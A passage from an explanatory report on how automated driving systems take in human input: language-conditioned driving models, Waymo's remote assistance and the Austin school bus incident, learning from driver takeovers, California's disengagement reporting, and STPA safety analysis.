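Deleting stored commands should be enough if the software works as intended. The check on the first command is a backup in case it doesn't, because a truck driving straight down a motorway should not need to begin with a sharp turn. The age limit protects against a computer that freezes after the system has engaged. At 110 km/h, the truck travels only about 3 metres in 0.1 seconds, so a command that old is still nearly current. But if the computer has frozen, the truck has no new plan to follow, so the driver needs the alert immediately.

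TuSimple grounded its fleet after the crash and says it added automated checks to all its systems to prevent the same human error, according to CDLLife. Regulation 157 similarly allows lane keeping to activate only after a successful self-check. The software should run this check because the people in the cab may not know the computer isn't ready, and at motorway speed they would find out only when the wheel moved.

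## Acting on spoken warnings and remote advice

People who can't reach a steering wheel or pedal often know something useful about the road. A passenger may see a cyclist, a worker in a distant operations centre may be looking at the car's camera feed, or a police officer may be waving traffic away from a fire. The software has to turn this information into a speed or a path and allow for the chance that the information is wrong.

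### How a driving model takes in a warning

Some driving models accept ordinary sentences along with sensor data. Shao, Hu and colleagues (2023) believed the model they described in *LMDrive* was the first to use a large language model to drive a simulated car continuously, so that each action affected what came next.

LMDrive's vision encoder converts each set of camera images and lidar points into about 400 tokens, which are small blocks of numbers, and a second component compresses them to four. The language model receives the compressed tokens from recent frames and the instruction. It predicts the points the car should drive through next, and simple controllers convert them into steering, throttle and braking.

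The model accepts navigation instructions, such as "Turn left at the next T-junction", and notices, such as "Please watch out for the pedestrians up ahead." The team trained the model on recordings of a simulated expert driver that had access to the true state of the scene. Whenever something dangerous happened, such as a person running out from a hidden spot, the team attached a notice to the recording. The model could then learn to connect the words with the way the expert drove, without the notice adding a pedestrian to a list of detected objects.

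The team built versions of LMDrive on several language models and tested two of them with and without notices.

| Events per km | LLaVA-v1.5, no notices | LLaVA-v1.5, notices | Vicuna-v1.5, no notices | Vicuna-v1.5, notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
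| Red-light violations | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| Leaving the road | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Getting stuck | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Notices roughly halved both red-light violations and collisions with other vehicles. Both versions still drove very badly, hitting another vehicle every six or seven kilometres even with notices.

The test is weaker evidence about unreliable passengers, because the notices came when there was a real hazard. A passenger who shouts "Watch out!" at every parked car provides much less information, as does a driver who often brakes hard for no reason. One version also got stuck slightly more often with notices, possibly because it was too cautious. The team had tried to prevent that by removing the notices from 75% of the training clips.

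LMDrive also had to reject misleading instructions, such as an order to change to the left lane on a road with only one lane. In training, the team marked these instructions as completed after about one second, so the model learned to drive on. In one test example, an order to turn right from a left-only lane made the model slow down and keep to a safe path. But each misleading instruction lasted only a second or two before a correct one replaced it. The test didn't include a passenger who keeps repeating an unsafe order, and the overall driving scores don't show how often the model rejected misleading instructions.

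### Driving well while ignoring the words

A model that ignores everything people say will reject every misleading instruction. It can also appear to follow instructions, because if it always turns left at a certain junction, it succeeds whenever someone asks for a left turn there.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that such a model can't pass. Each model is run from the same starting point in the same simulated scene, once for each of two feasible but mutually exclusive instructions, such as turning left and going straight. The test uses 64 pairs of instructions in three wordings each, for a total of 192 pairs and 384 runs per model.

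| Model | Single instructions completed | Pairs completed | Safety margin on other routes (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24% | 0% | 88.84 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07% | 1.04% | 70.10 |
| SimLingo | 7.81% | 1.04% | 62.30 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1.82% | 0% | 76.68 |
| OneVL | 0.52% | 0% | 77.72 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.26% | 0% | 77.43 |

LMDrive completed the most individual instructions and had the best safety margin, but it never completed both of the opposite instructions in a pair. No model completed more than two of the 192 pairs, and none completed a pair in all three wordings. Across the six models, 93.2% of successful runs had no matching success under the opposite instruction.

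These criteria were strict, requiring the right exit or parking space within a deadline. Under looser criteria, SimLingo satisfied both instructions in 36% of pairs, so the words do have some effect. The test also used commands rather than warnings. A model might respond better to "watch out" than to an instruction to park in space B204, but these results don't show that it does.

You et al. also tested six cases in which the instruction was unsafe or impossible. LMDrive stayed safe in five but gave the required refusal in only two. Across 36 attempts, the six models fully succeeded three times, each time by refusing. None of the 24 attempts that called for a safe alternative succeeded. Ignoring "overtake now" can keep a car safe, but a car that also ignores "there's a child behind that van" loses the benefit of the warning.

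*doPlan* (2026) compared four models on 4,315 examples from its dataset of passenger instructions for recorded drives. The models' predicted paths were about as far from the recorded ones with the correct instruction as with the opposite instruction or one from an unrelated scene. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that passenger instructions measurably changed the path planned by a system called OpenEMMA, and that phrasing and clarity affected the result. Both findings can be true, since an instruction can change a path without changing it in the way the passenger wanted.

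*Cartender* (2026) attributes models' failure to follow instructions to their training data. Each recording contains only one drive through a scene, so a model that ignores the instruction can fit the recording as well as one that follows it. The paper proposes using a second model to suggest other drives that the scene would have allowed, with an instruction for each. Instructions that the scene rules out are used as examples of what to refuse. This seems a sensible way to teach a model when to follow or refuse an instruction, which LMDrive's training did only in part.

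All of these are research results, and they don't show what the driving software in a car on sale does with a shouted warning.

### The request, the reply and the right to reject it

Driverless cars also receive advice from people working remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this, and all replied by letter: Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had already explained its system in a blog post.

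According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car and the remote agent communicate mainly through questions and answers. If traffic cones are arranged unusually, for example, the software may send the agent a question about which lane they close. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent then answers the question, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.

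The software keeps using its own sensors while it waits for a remote agent's reply and after the reply arrives. It can use the advice, delay acting on it or reject it. In its letter, Waymo cites a video in which the car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. It also says, without giving figures, that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

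Nobody watches Waymo's cars continuously. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

Letting driving software reject advice protects against some errors much better than others. If an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the software can reject it because the sensors can detect the cyclist. But when the software requests help because its evidence is unclear, it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

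### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on what followed.

An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a bus showing these signals. The NTSB has not yet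 determined the probable cause.

Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question. But the NTSB gives only the order of events, so it isn't clear whether the software treated the other drivers' behaviour as evidence. It would have been poor evidence, because people often pass school buses illegally.

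The car had already made the right decision but reversed it after accepting a wrong input, which is a different failure from ignoring a driver.

A better answer from the agent wouldn't have fixed everything, since Waymo's cars had a history of passing school buses. Shepardson reports at least 19 such violations in Texas before the company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. Waymo said at the time that a software problem had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding. The Austin school district had counted five incidents in November after an earlier update. It asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was fixed, and Waymo refused.

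Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, wrote *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* before NTSB released its preliminary findings. He describes the updates as two failed fixes and asks what should make a company suspend operations when it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. He estimates that Waymo's record with school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. That estimate is rough, but the school district was right about the danger, and Waymo could have acted on its warning without changing any software.

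### When a second check is worth the delay

We can treat the agent's "No" as evidence in a Bayesian update, just like a press of the brake. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the bus's signals are active before it asks, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time, whichever answer is correct. A "No" is then 49 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on, so it lowers the estimate to 16%. These numbers are invented, because NTSB has not published the software's confidence or the agents' error rate.

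| Estimate before asking | After one "No", if agents err 2% of the time | After one "No", if agents err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 16% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% | 92% |

Software that treats the reply as a fact assumes an error rate of zero, which would make every estimate in the table zero. The real error rate may also be higher than an agent's average error rate in training, because if the software settles most questions before an agent answers, agents mostly decide the hard ones.

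A 16% chance of passing a bus while children are boarding is far too high. The car could ask a second agent and drive on only if that agent also says "No". Suppose the second answer takes 10 seconds, and passing a loading bus is as bad as waiting needlessly for 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours). If the two agents' mistakes are independent, the expected losses are as follows.

| Estimate before asking | Estimate after one "No" | Cost of driving on (seconds) | Cost with a second check (seconds) |
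|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 2 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.23% | 23 | 10 |
| 50% | 2% | 200 | 14 |
| 90% | 16% | 1,552 | 41 |

The second check is worth the delay whenever the first estimate was above about 5%. The table leaves out the small harm from a mistaken "Yes" by the second agent.

The benefit shrinks if both agents tend to make the same mistake. If the second agent repeats half of the first agent's errors, perhaps because the bus's lights are hard to see on the video, the figure in the last row rises from 41 to 786 seconds. Waiting a minute for the bus to fold in its stop arms would then be much better than asking again.

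The wording of the question also matters. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. With separate questions, the car's software could detect when an agent denies something the sensors have clearly established. If an agent says that a large yellow bus isn't a school bus, the software should treat the agent's other answers as unreliable.

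Extra checks require many more staff when many cars need them at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic signals. Waymo reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The vehicles are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they may also send a request to remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to proceed. If 800 cars each sent one request a minute and each answer took an agent 10 seconds, Waymo would need 133 agents answering without a break, nearly twice the number it had on duty worldwide two months later.

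School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled in intersections during the blackout and blocked emergency vehicles. A second check is therefore better suited to rare questions with serious consequences, such as those about school buses, than to every dark traffic signal in a city.

### What the companies told the Senate

All seven companies told the senator that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. May Mobility said its software must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Zoox said its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, including when the remote worker has seen outdated information. Aurora said that if nobody answers a request, its trucks make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

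*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. The case does show that a wrong answer can lead to an illegal manoeuvre, but a car that can reject advice may still follow bad advice it fails to recognise as bad. May Mobility also says in its letter that agents can approve choices outside the car's pre-approved driving behaviour, so advice can expand as well as restrict what a car will do.

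The senator's staff also criticise all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their cars receive help. Nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate without knowing the number of requests. Motional did disclose that obstacles such as parked vehicles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but not how many interactions there were.

Two of the inquiry's other concerns, overseas agents and slow connections, fit the Austin case less well. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. They make up about half of its agents and hold Philippine driving licences, but the agent who answered "No" was in Michigan. The staff also ask whether the agent received outdated information over a slow connection. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A delay that short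 would hardly matter when a bus is standing still with its lights flashing, though the connection could have been slower than usual that morning.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that one extra input can be enough to make someone a driver, and that a Waymo car asking for help might count as Level 2 until it gets an answer. This is a minority reading of the SAE levels. The standard defines remote assistance as information or advice, and Waymo's car can keep driving or pull over without it. Still, if a car will pass a bus only after someone answers "No" to its question, that answer has as much effect as pressing the accelerator.

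### When the remote person drives

Of the seven, only Tesla lets its remote operators drive the car directly. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort for moving a car that is stuck in a bad position. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Operators can also nudge the car forwards or backwards a short distance, change its path or restart its systems.

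Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Tesla didn't give figures for its delay, but the senator's staff cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes 0.3 seconds to come back, a car doing 10 mph travels about 7 metres before it starts to brake. At 2 mph it travels about 1.4 metres.

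The senator also asked for details of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential. Tesla didn't answer the question in its letter, and said only that answering some of the senator's other questions would reveal trade secrets. The letter therefore doesn't establish whether errors by remote drivers have contributed to crashes of Tesla's robotaxis. The crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA could help answer that, if the descriptions of each crash identify who was in control. Waymo and Zoox say they don't ask NHTSA to keep those descriptions confidential.

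### Passengers, police and firefighters

A passenger in a driverless taxi has no brake pedal, so a spoken request may have to go through another person. In Tesla's robotaxis, riders can ask for help and talk with a remote operator, who can send advice or commands to the car. This works for a rider who feels ill or wants a different destination, but it is too slow for a hazard, because a car at 35 mph travels 78 metres in the five seconds it might take to explain the problem. Motional's remote agents can't hear the cabin.

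A stop button is faster but, like a brake pedal, doesn't convey a reason. The rider may want to get out, in which case the car needs to find a safe place to stop, or may have seen a child between parked cars, in which case it needs to slow down immediately. A carefully designed car would slow at once and then look for a place to pull over, since slowing for a few seconds usually does little harm if nothing is wrong.

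The risk of obeying a hand signal from outside the car depends on what the person wants the car to do. If a stranger in a yellow jacket signals "stop", obeying usually only delays the car, though someone could abuse the signal to trap a passenger. If the same person waves the car through a red light, obeying could cause a crash, so the software should require stronger evidence that the person has authority and that the junction is clear. Waymo says its cars already follow crossing guards' signals, but its 2024 post gives no success rate.

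The documented failures mostly involve cars that stopped and stayed in the way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that during a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a stalled Waymo car and drove it out of the way. School Bus Fleet reports that first responders have intervened in at least six similar incidents. These accounts don't establish whether the cars failed to recognise the responders' signals or recognised them but found no safe path.

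Waymo has a remote tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo built it to move cars from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, and as of February 2026 had never used it outside training. At that speed, a car moves 10 metres in about 11 seconds, which could be quicker than calling an officer away from an emergency. But somebody has to check the space around the car before it moves, because firefighters may be kneeling beside it or running hoses across the road.

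## Learning from interventions after the drive

A driver who brakes for a truck that the sensors missed prevents one crash, but other cars with the same software will keep making the mistake until the manufacturer corrects it. To correct it, engineers have to record the intervention, replay the scene without it and judge whether the driver needed to act. If so, they label what the software should have done, retrain the software and recalibrate its confidence.

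### From the log to a label

A useful log records the software's plan separately from the driver's actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends recording the driving before, during and after an intervention. The record should also contain the trigger, the action the software proposed, the action that followed and the outcome. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used logs from production cars in three Chinese cities. At every takeover, these cars save sensor data, plans and driver input from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after.

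Suppose one such recording comes from a car travelling at 110 km/h whose driver brakes hard, at 8 m/s², 90 metres from a stopped truck. The software's operating threshold is again 0.6.

| Time before the driver brakes | Distance to truck | Truck's score | Confidence that the lane is clear | Software's plan | Label: truck in lane, brake at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 182 m | 0.35 | 97% | Hold speed | 2.6 m/s² |
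| 2 s | 151 m | 0.40 | 96% | Hold speed | 3.2 m/s² |
| 1 s | 121 m | 0.45 | 95% | Hold speed | 4.0 m/s² |
| 0 s | 90 m | 0.50 | 93% | Hold speed | 5.5 m/s² |

The last column gives the steady braking that would stop the car 5 metres short of the truck. Labelling the truck is easy because it is obvious in the later frames and a person can trace it back to the frames where it was only a few pixels wide.

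Judging whether the driver needed to brake is harder. At a constant speed the car would have reached the truck in 2.9 seconds, but the software might have detected the truck in that time. The driver stopped 32 metres short, so to find out, engineers need camera images from places the car never reached. For their tests, Ren and colleagues render such images with 4D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a moving scene from recordings so that a computer can draw it from new positions. If the truck's score passes 0.6 at 60 metres in the replay and the car then brakes at its usual 3 m/s², it hits the truck at about 86 km/h, which means the driver was right to brake.

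Copying the driver would be a poor label for the planner, which would learn to hold its speed until 90 metres and then brake hard. Ren and colleagues also try starting the recorded correction at five earlier times, from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds before the driver acted. In our example, the same braking two seconds earlier would stop the car 93 metres short of the truck, which is safe but far too cautious. So they add the model's own 32 plans and three randomly altered copies of each, some of which may slow down more gently. A separate network then scores all the candidates.

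Retraining changes the software's confidence scores, so engineers have to refit any correction applied to them, such as temperature scaling. The calibration set should include intervention recordings, weighted by how common interventions are in real driving. Suppose "clear lane" estimates are wrong in 30% of intervention clips and 1% of ordinary ones. In a calibration set with equal numbers of each, 15.5% are wrong. If interventions make up 0.1% of real driving, only about 1% of estimates are wrong on the road, so software calibrated on the unweighted set would be badly underconfident.

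### Danger or taste

Most interventions are harder to interpret than braking for a truck. *DTCCL* (2025), which retrains planners for autonomous buses, defines its disengagement data as

$$\mathcal{D}=\{(s_t,a_t)\mid a_t\neq\pi(s_t),\ \text{disengagement at }t\}$$

where $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the driver's action and $\pi(s_t)$ the planner's. This set includes drivers who avoided a crash and drivers who just like to take bends slowly.

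*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Porsche, distinguishes mandatory interventions, which the system's design requires, from voluntary ones, which the driver chooses to make. The distinction comes from a 2016 framework by Lu and colleagues. In an earlier study on real roads, the Porsche group found that most interventions were voluntary, such as changes of speed with no traffic ahead. Drivers also repeated them in particular places, for example in a few bends on their commute but not in similar bends elsewhere. Schwager and colleagues cite another of their group's papers as showing that neural networks can tell the two kinds apart, but they give no accuracy figure.

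Their new study tested a cruise control that learns from voluntary interventions. It already slows for bends and speed limits. After each drive, the adaptive version shifts the driver's pedal inputs earlier by up to three seconds, to allow for late reactions. It then averages the driver's speed with its own:

$$v_{\text{new}}(d)=\frac{v_{\text{system}}(d)+v_{\text{driver}}(d)}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the position on the road. Averaging compensates for drivers who overreact, and a filter smooths the result. The car directly copies changes to the set speed.

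The 43 participants all worked for one organisation and regularly used driver assistance. In a moving simulator, they drove a 4.5 km rural route three times with the ordinary system, intervening as they liked on two drives and not at all on the other. They then did the same with the adaptive system.

| | Ordinary | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speed and acceleration (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
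| Share of driving time with any intervention active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

All these differences were statistically significant, and 34 of the 43 participants gave the adaptive system a higher general rating. But everyone drove it last, when they knew the route better, and they knew beforehand that the systems adjusted to them in some way. Part of the fall in set-speed interventions comes from how the team counted them. With the ordinary system, a changed speed counted for as long as it was active, whereas the adaptive system stored the change, and only new changes counted.

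The study is decent evidence that people like a car that remembers their preferred speeds. The system could handle every situation on the route, so the results don't show how it would respond when a driver intervenes because of a hazard. The car also learned from accidental inputs, which drivers found irritating to undo.

The same averaging would handle the missed truck badly. At the end of the braking, the driver's speed was zero and the system's was 110 km/h, so the car would slow to about 55 km/h at that spot every morning, even after the truck had gone.

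### Finding the cause automatically

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, look for the cause of a disengagement in the behaviour of other road users. Their method uses a model trained on the planner's past driving to sample 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If a road user's real position had a probability below 0.01%, the method treats the behaviour as new to the planner and that moment as the start of the problem. If no road user's behaviour was that unlikely, it classifies the disengagement as casual and leaves it out of the training.

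The team tested the method on 2,400 frames from ordinary driving, which they assumed to be casual disengagements. It classified 92.5% of them as casual, and 99.7% when it considered only objects within 20 metres. Neither figure measures how often the method recognises a real failure, because a method that called every frame casual would score 100%.

In another test, the perception software missed litter on the road, and the method correctly found no fault with the planner in 568 of 600 frames. A stopped truck does nothing unusual either, so the method would probably exclude our example too. That makes sense if engineers are only retraining the planner, but they would still have to send the recording to whoever maintains the perception software.

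Replaying the traffic creates another difficulty. Road users who repeat their recorded movements exactly can't respond when the simulated car behaves differently, but if they do respond, the cyclist who caused the takeover may never ride into the road. Zhou and colleagues switch at random between recorded and responsive traffic during training. In simulated cases where a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road, a planner trained directly on the logs crashed in 45% of tests. The planner trained with their method never crashed, but it got stuck in 18%. In cases where another vehicle cut in, crashes fell from 42% to 6%.

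### Copying the driver's corrections

The simplest way to train a driving model is to have it copy recordings of human driving. Small errors then take it into situations that the recordings don't contain, where it makes larger ones. An older method called DAgger collects a human's corrections in those situations, but it switches control between human and model at random, which makes people steer unnaturally. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the human decide when to take over and when to hand back:

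```
train the model on ordinary human driving
repeat:
    let the model drive until the human takes over
    record the model's doubt at that moment
    while the human drives:
        store what the sensors measured
        store what the human did
    when the human hands back, let the model drive
    after enough drives, retrain on all stored driving
```

They tested it on a road with stationary cars to weave between, in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. In simulation, the model crashed or left the road less often than models trained by DAgger or by copying alone, and it learned more steadily.

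HG-DAgger stores only the driver's recovery, though the mistake usually comes before the takeover. Zhou and colleagues found that training from the moment of takeover brought almost no improvement. Ren and colleagues correct the path from the six seconds before the takeover, replacing the recorded path only when a candidate path scores clearly higher.

They started with 11,162 takeover recordings and tested the retrained models on 587 reconstructed scenes that they had kept out of training.

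| Training | Scenes completed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70.87% |
| Copying the recorded driving | 75.30% |
| Learning from the scoring network's ratings as rewards | 77.34% |
| Copying the corrected paths | 81.60% |

When another vehicle cut in, copying the recordings directly lowered the model's success rate from 86.94% to 84.90%. In a separate comparison, replacing too many of the recorded paths before takeovers also lowered success. The standard method replaced 34% of them and succeeded in 81.39% of scenes, while a version that replaced 78% succeeded in 79.36%.

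These are good results for takeovers by real drivers, but they come from simulation. Other vehicles in the scenes followed their recorded movements whatever the car did. All the scenes also came from takeover logs, so the test can't show whether ordinary driving got worse. The team retrained only the parts of the model that plan and select paths, so the planner couldn't learn to avoid a truck that didn't appear at all in the perception data.

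### Penalties and preferences

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to more reward. The simplest way to use interventions is to give a reward of −1 for each takeover and 0 otherwise, and to pass a shrinking share of the penalty back to earlier actions. If the share falls by 10% every tenth of a second, an action one second before the takeover gets −0.35 and one three seconds before gets −0.04. The model therefore learns mostly about the last moment before a takeover, and it gets no penalty for a mistake that the driver doesn't notice.

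Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, instead rebuild the takeover scene in a simple simulator and let the model try different responses there. At each step, the reward is

$$r=-d-c$$

where $d$ is the distance from the path taken after the takeover, and $c$ is 30 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise. The team also labels the second before the takeover with a warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision, because there is no expert driving to copy from that second.

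Their model had a driving score of 89.72 on Bench2Drive, a simulated test, compared with 84.79 for SimLingo, the model it started from. Average time to collision rose by 11.76%. But a program with perfect knowledge of the simulation made every takeover, for instance when it predicted a collision within a second. The program was never inattentive and never took over for comfort, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with human drivers.

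Preference learning treats a takeover as a judgement that one path was worse than another. Some methods pair the driver's path with the software's plan and train the model to prefer the driver's. Ren and colleagues avoid such pairs, because the car never finished following its plan and the recorded path may include the mistake itself. During the six seconds before a takeover, they only lower the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives, using the loss

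$$L=\ln\left(1+e^{\,s_{\text{recorded}}-\tilde{s}}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. The loss is 1.31 if the recorded path scores 1 point above that average and 0.31 if it scores 1 point below, so training pushes the recorded path's score down without treating any particular alternative as correct. The driving model succeeded in 81.39% of scenes with this loss, compared with 76.31% with paired preferences.

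### Predicting the next failure

Past takeovers can also help predict where the software will fail. HG-DAgger trains several networks to drive and measures doubt by how much their outputs differ. It records the doubt at each takeover and sets a threshold by averaging the last quarter of these records, which come from when the model is closest to its final form. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to assess the finished model and suggested that a car could use it to hand control to a more cautious system.

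The weakness of this method is that networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Suppose doubt at three takeovers was 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the threshold is their average, 0.5. At a fourth takeover, all the networks missed a truck, so they agreed and doubt was 0.05. Including the fourth takeover lowers the threshold to about 0.39, which produces more alarms elsewhere but still none for the truck. A predictor that used drivers' past braking in similar scenes might do better, but only where drivers had noticed the problem.

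### What the log leaves out

A log of interventions contains the errors that drivers noticed and had time to correct. If the car fails to detect a cyclist who then turns onto another road, the driver may never know. Drivers may also intervene less as they come to trust the system. Nordhoff and De Winter's interview study doesn't measure how interventions change over time, but it cites earlier research in which people tended to switch automation off when they trusted their own ability more than the machine's. When a driver takes over because they expect a failure, the log doesn't show whether the failure would have happened.

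These gaps can mislead a manufacturer. In an invented example, two versions of the software each estimate 10,000 times that the lane is clear. The later version drives more smoothly, so its drivers trust it more and watch it less.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 99% | 99.5% |
| Wrong estimates | 100 | 200 |
| Errors that drivers correct | 80 | 60 |
| Errors that nobody corrects | 20 | 140 |
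| Interventions for other reasons | 320 | 120 |
| **Total interventions** | **400** | **180** |

Between the earlier version and the later one, interventions fell by 55%, while errors doubled and uncorrected errors rose sevenfold. The earlier version was calibrated, but the later one is right 98% of the time at a stated confidence of 99.5%. If engineers count every uncorrected estimate as right, the later version appears to be right 99.4% of the time, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated.

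Engineers can detect the problem by labelling a random sample of driving in which nobody intervened. In 1,000 such estimates, they would find about two errors from the earlier version and 14 from the later one. This takes far more work than counting takeovers, because people have to check many uneventful recordings. *Physical AI* also warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean the system has improved if failures increase.

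### California's disengagement reports

For years, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report their disengagements annually. Journalists and researchers could divide the distance driven by the number of disengagements. Zhou and colleagues, for example, cite a US average of 47,000 km per disengagement as a milestone.

Such averages are often imprecise. If a company has four disengagements in 188,000 km, its average is also 47,000 km, but with so few events the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 18,000 and 172,000 km. Comparing companies is even harder because they drive on different roads with different test drivers. A company could learn something from its own counts if its routes, drivers and reporting rules stayed the same. A sudden rise in disengagements after an update would be a good reason to inspect the recordings.

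The reporting rule also left room for judgement. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted when the technology failed or safe operation required one. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the old rule in its *Final Statement of Reasons* as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the narrower wording could report far fewer disengagements than one that reported every deactivation, even if their cars drove identically.

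The reports also left out deployed fleets, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver who could intervene. These rules don't cover Level 2 cars, so the reports can't show how often ordinary drivers override driver assistance.

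California dropped disengagement reports in new rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026. Some provisions take effect immediately and others in stages, according to the DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV said it dropped the reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies had argued for a narrower measure that excluded routine deactivations.

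| New report | What it covers | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction or degraded performance | Testing and deployed |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Testing and deployed |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
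| Distance | Total miles travelled | Testing and deployed |

Companies must also report crashes for both kinds of vehicle. The new data should be more useful for some purposes, such as measuring how often driverless cars block a road, but may be less useful for finding silent errors. If a test car detects a stopped truck late and brakes hard, the company has to report it. But if the car misses the truck and the test driver brakes, the hard-braking rule doesn't apply, because it covers only braking in autonomous mode. The takeover might count as a system failure, which the DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis", but a company could argue that one missed truck doesn't meet that definition.

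## Testing the response to driver input and proving it safe

Logs show how a system responded when drivers intervened. Before a car goes on sale, its manufacturer also needs an argument, backed by evidence, that the car will respond safely to inputs nobody has recorded yet. Engineers call this argument a safety case, and it starts with a list of what could go wrong.

### When releasing control is dangerous

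System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one way to make that list. The analyst starts from a command and looks for circumstances that would make it dangerous, even if every part works as designed. In the Tempe crash, for example, the one-second delay before braking worked as Uber intended. With many older methods, the analyst starts from a broken part and traces the consequences.

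Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that lead to them, such as a car heading for an obstacle. Next they draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback they get. They then look for unsafe versions of each command. The table lists these for "release control to the driver", with invented time limits.

| Fault in the command | Example | Requirement |
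|---|---|---|
| Not given | The driver steers round a stopped truck and the motor keeps resisting | Release the steering within 0.2 s of a deliberate input, whatever the planner's confidence |
| Given wrongly | A knee knocks the wheel and the car stops steering | If nobody is holding the wheel after a release, sound an alert and resume lane centring within 0.5 s |
| Too early | After a transition demand, the car lets go when a hand first touches the wheel | Keep steering until the driver is holding the wheel and watching the road |
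| Too late | The driver presses the off switch during a lane change and gets the wheel back in the next lane | Release within 0.2 s of the press, at any point in a manoeuvre |
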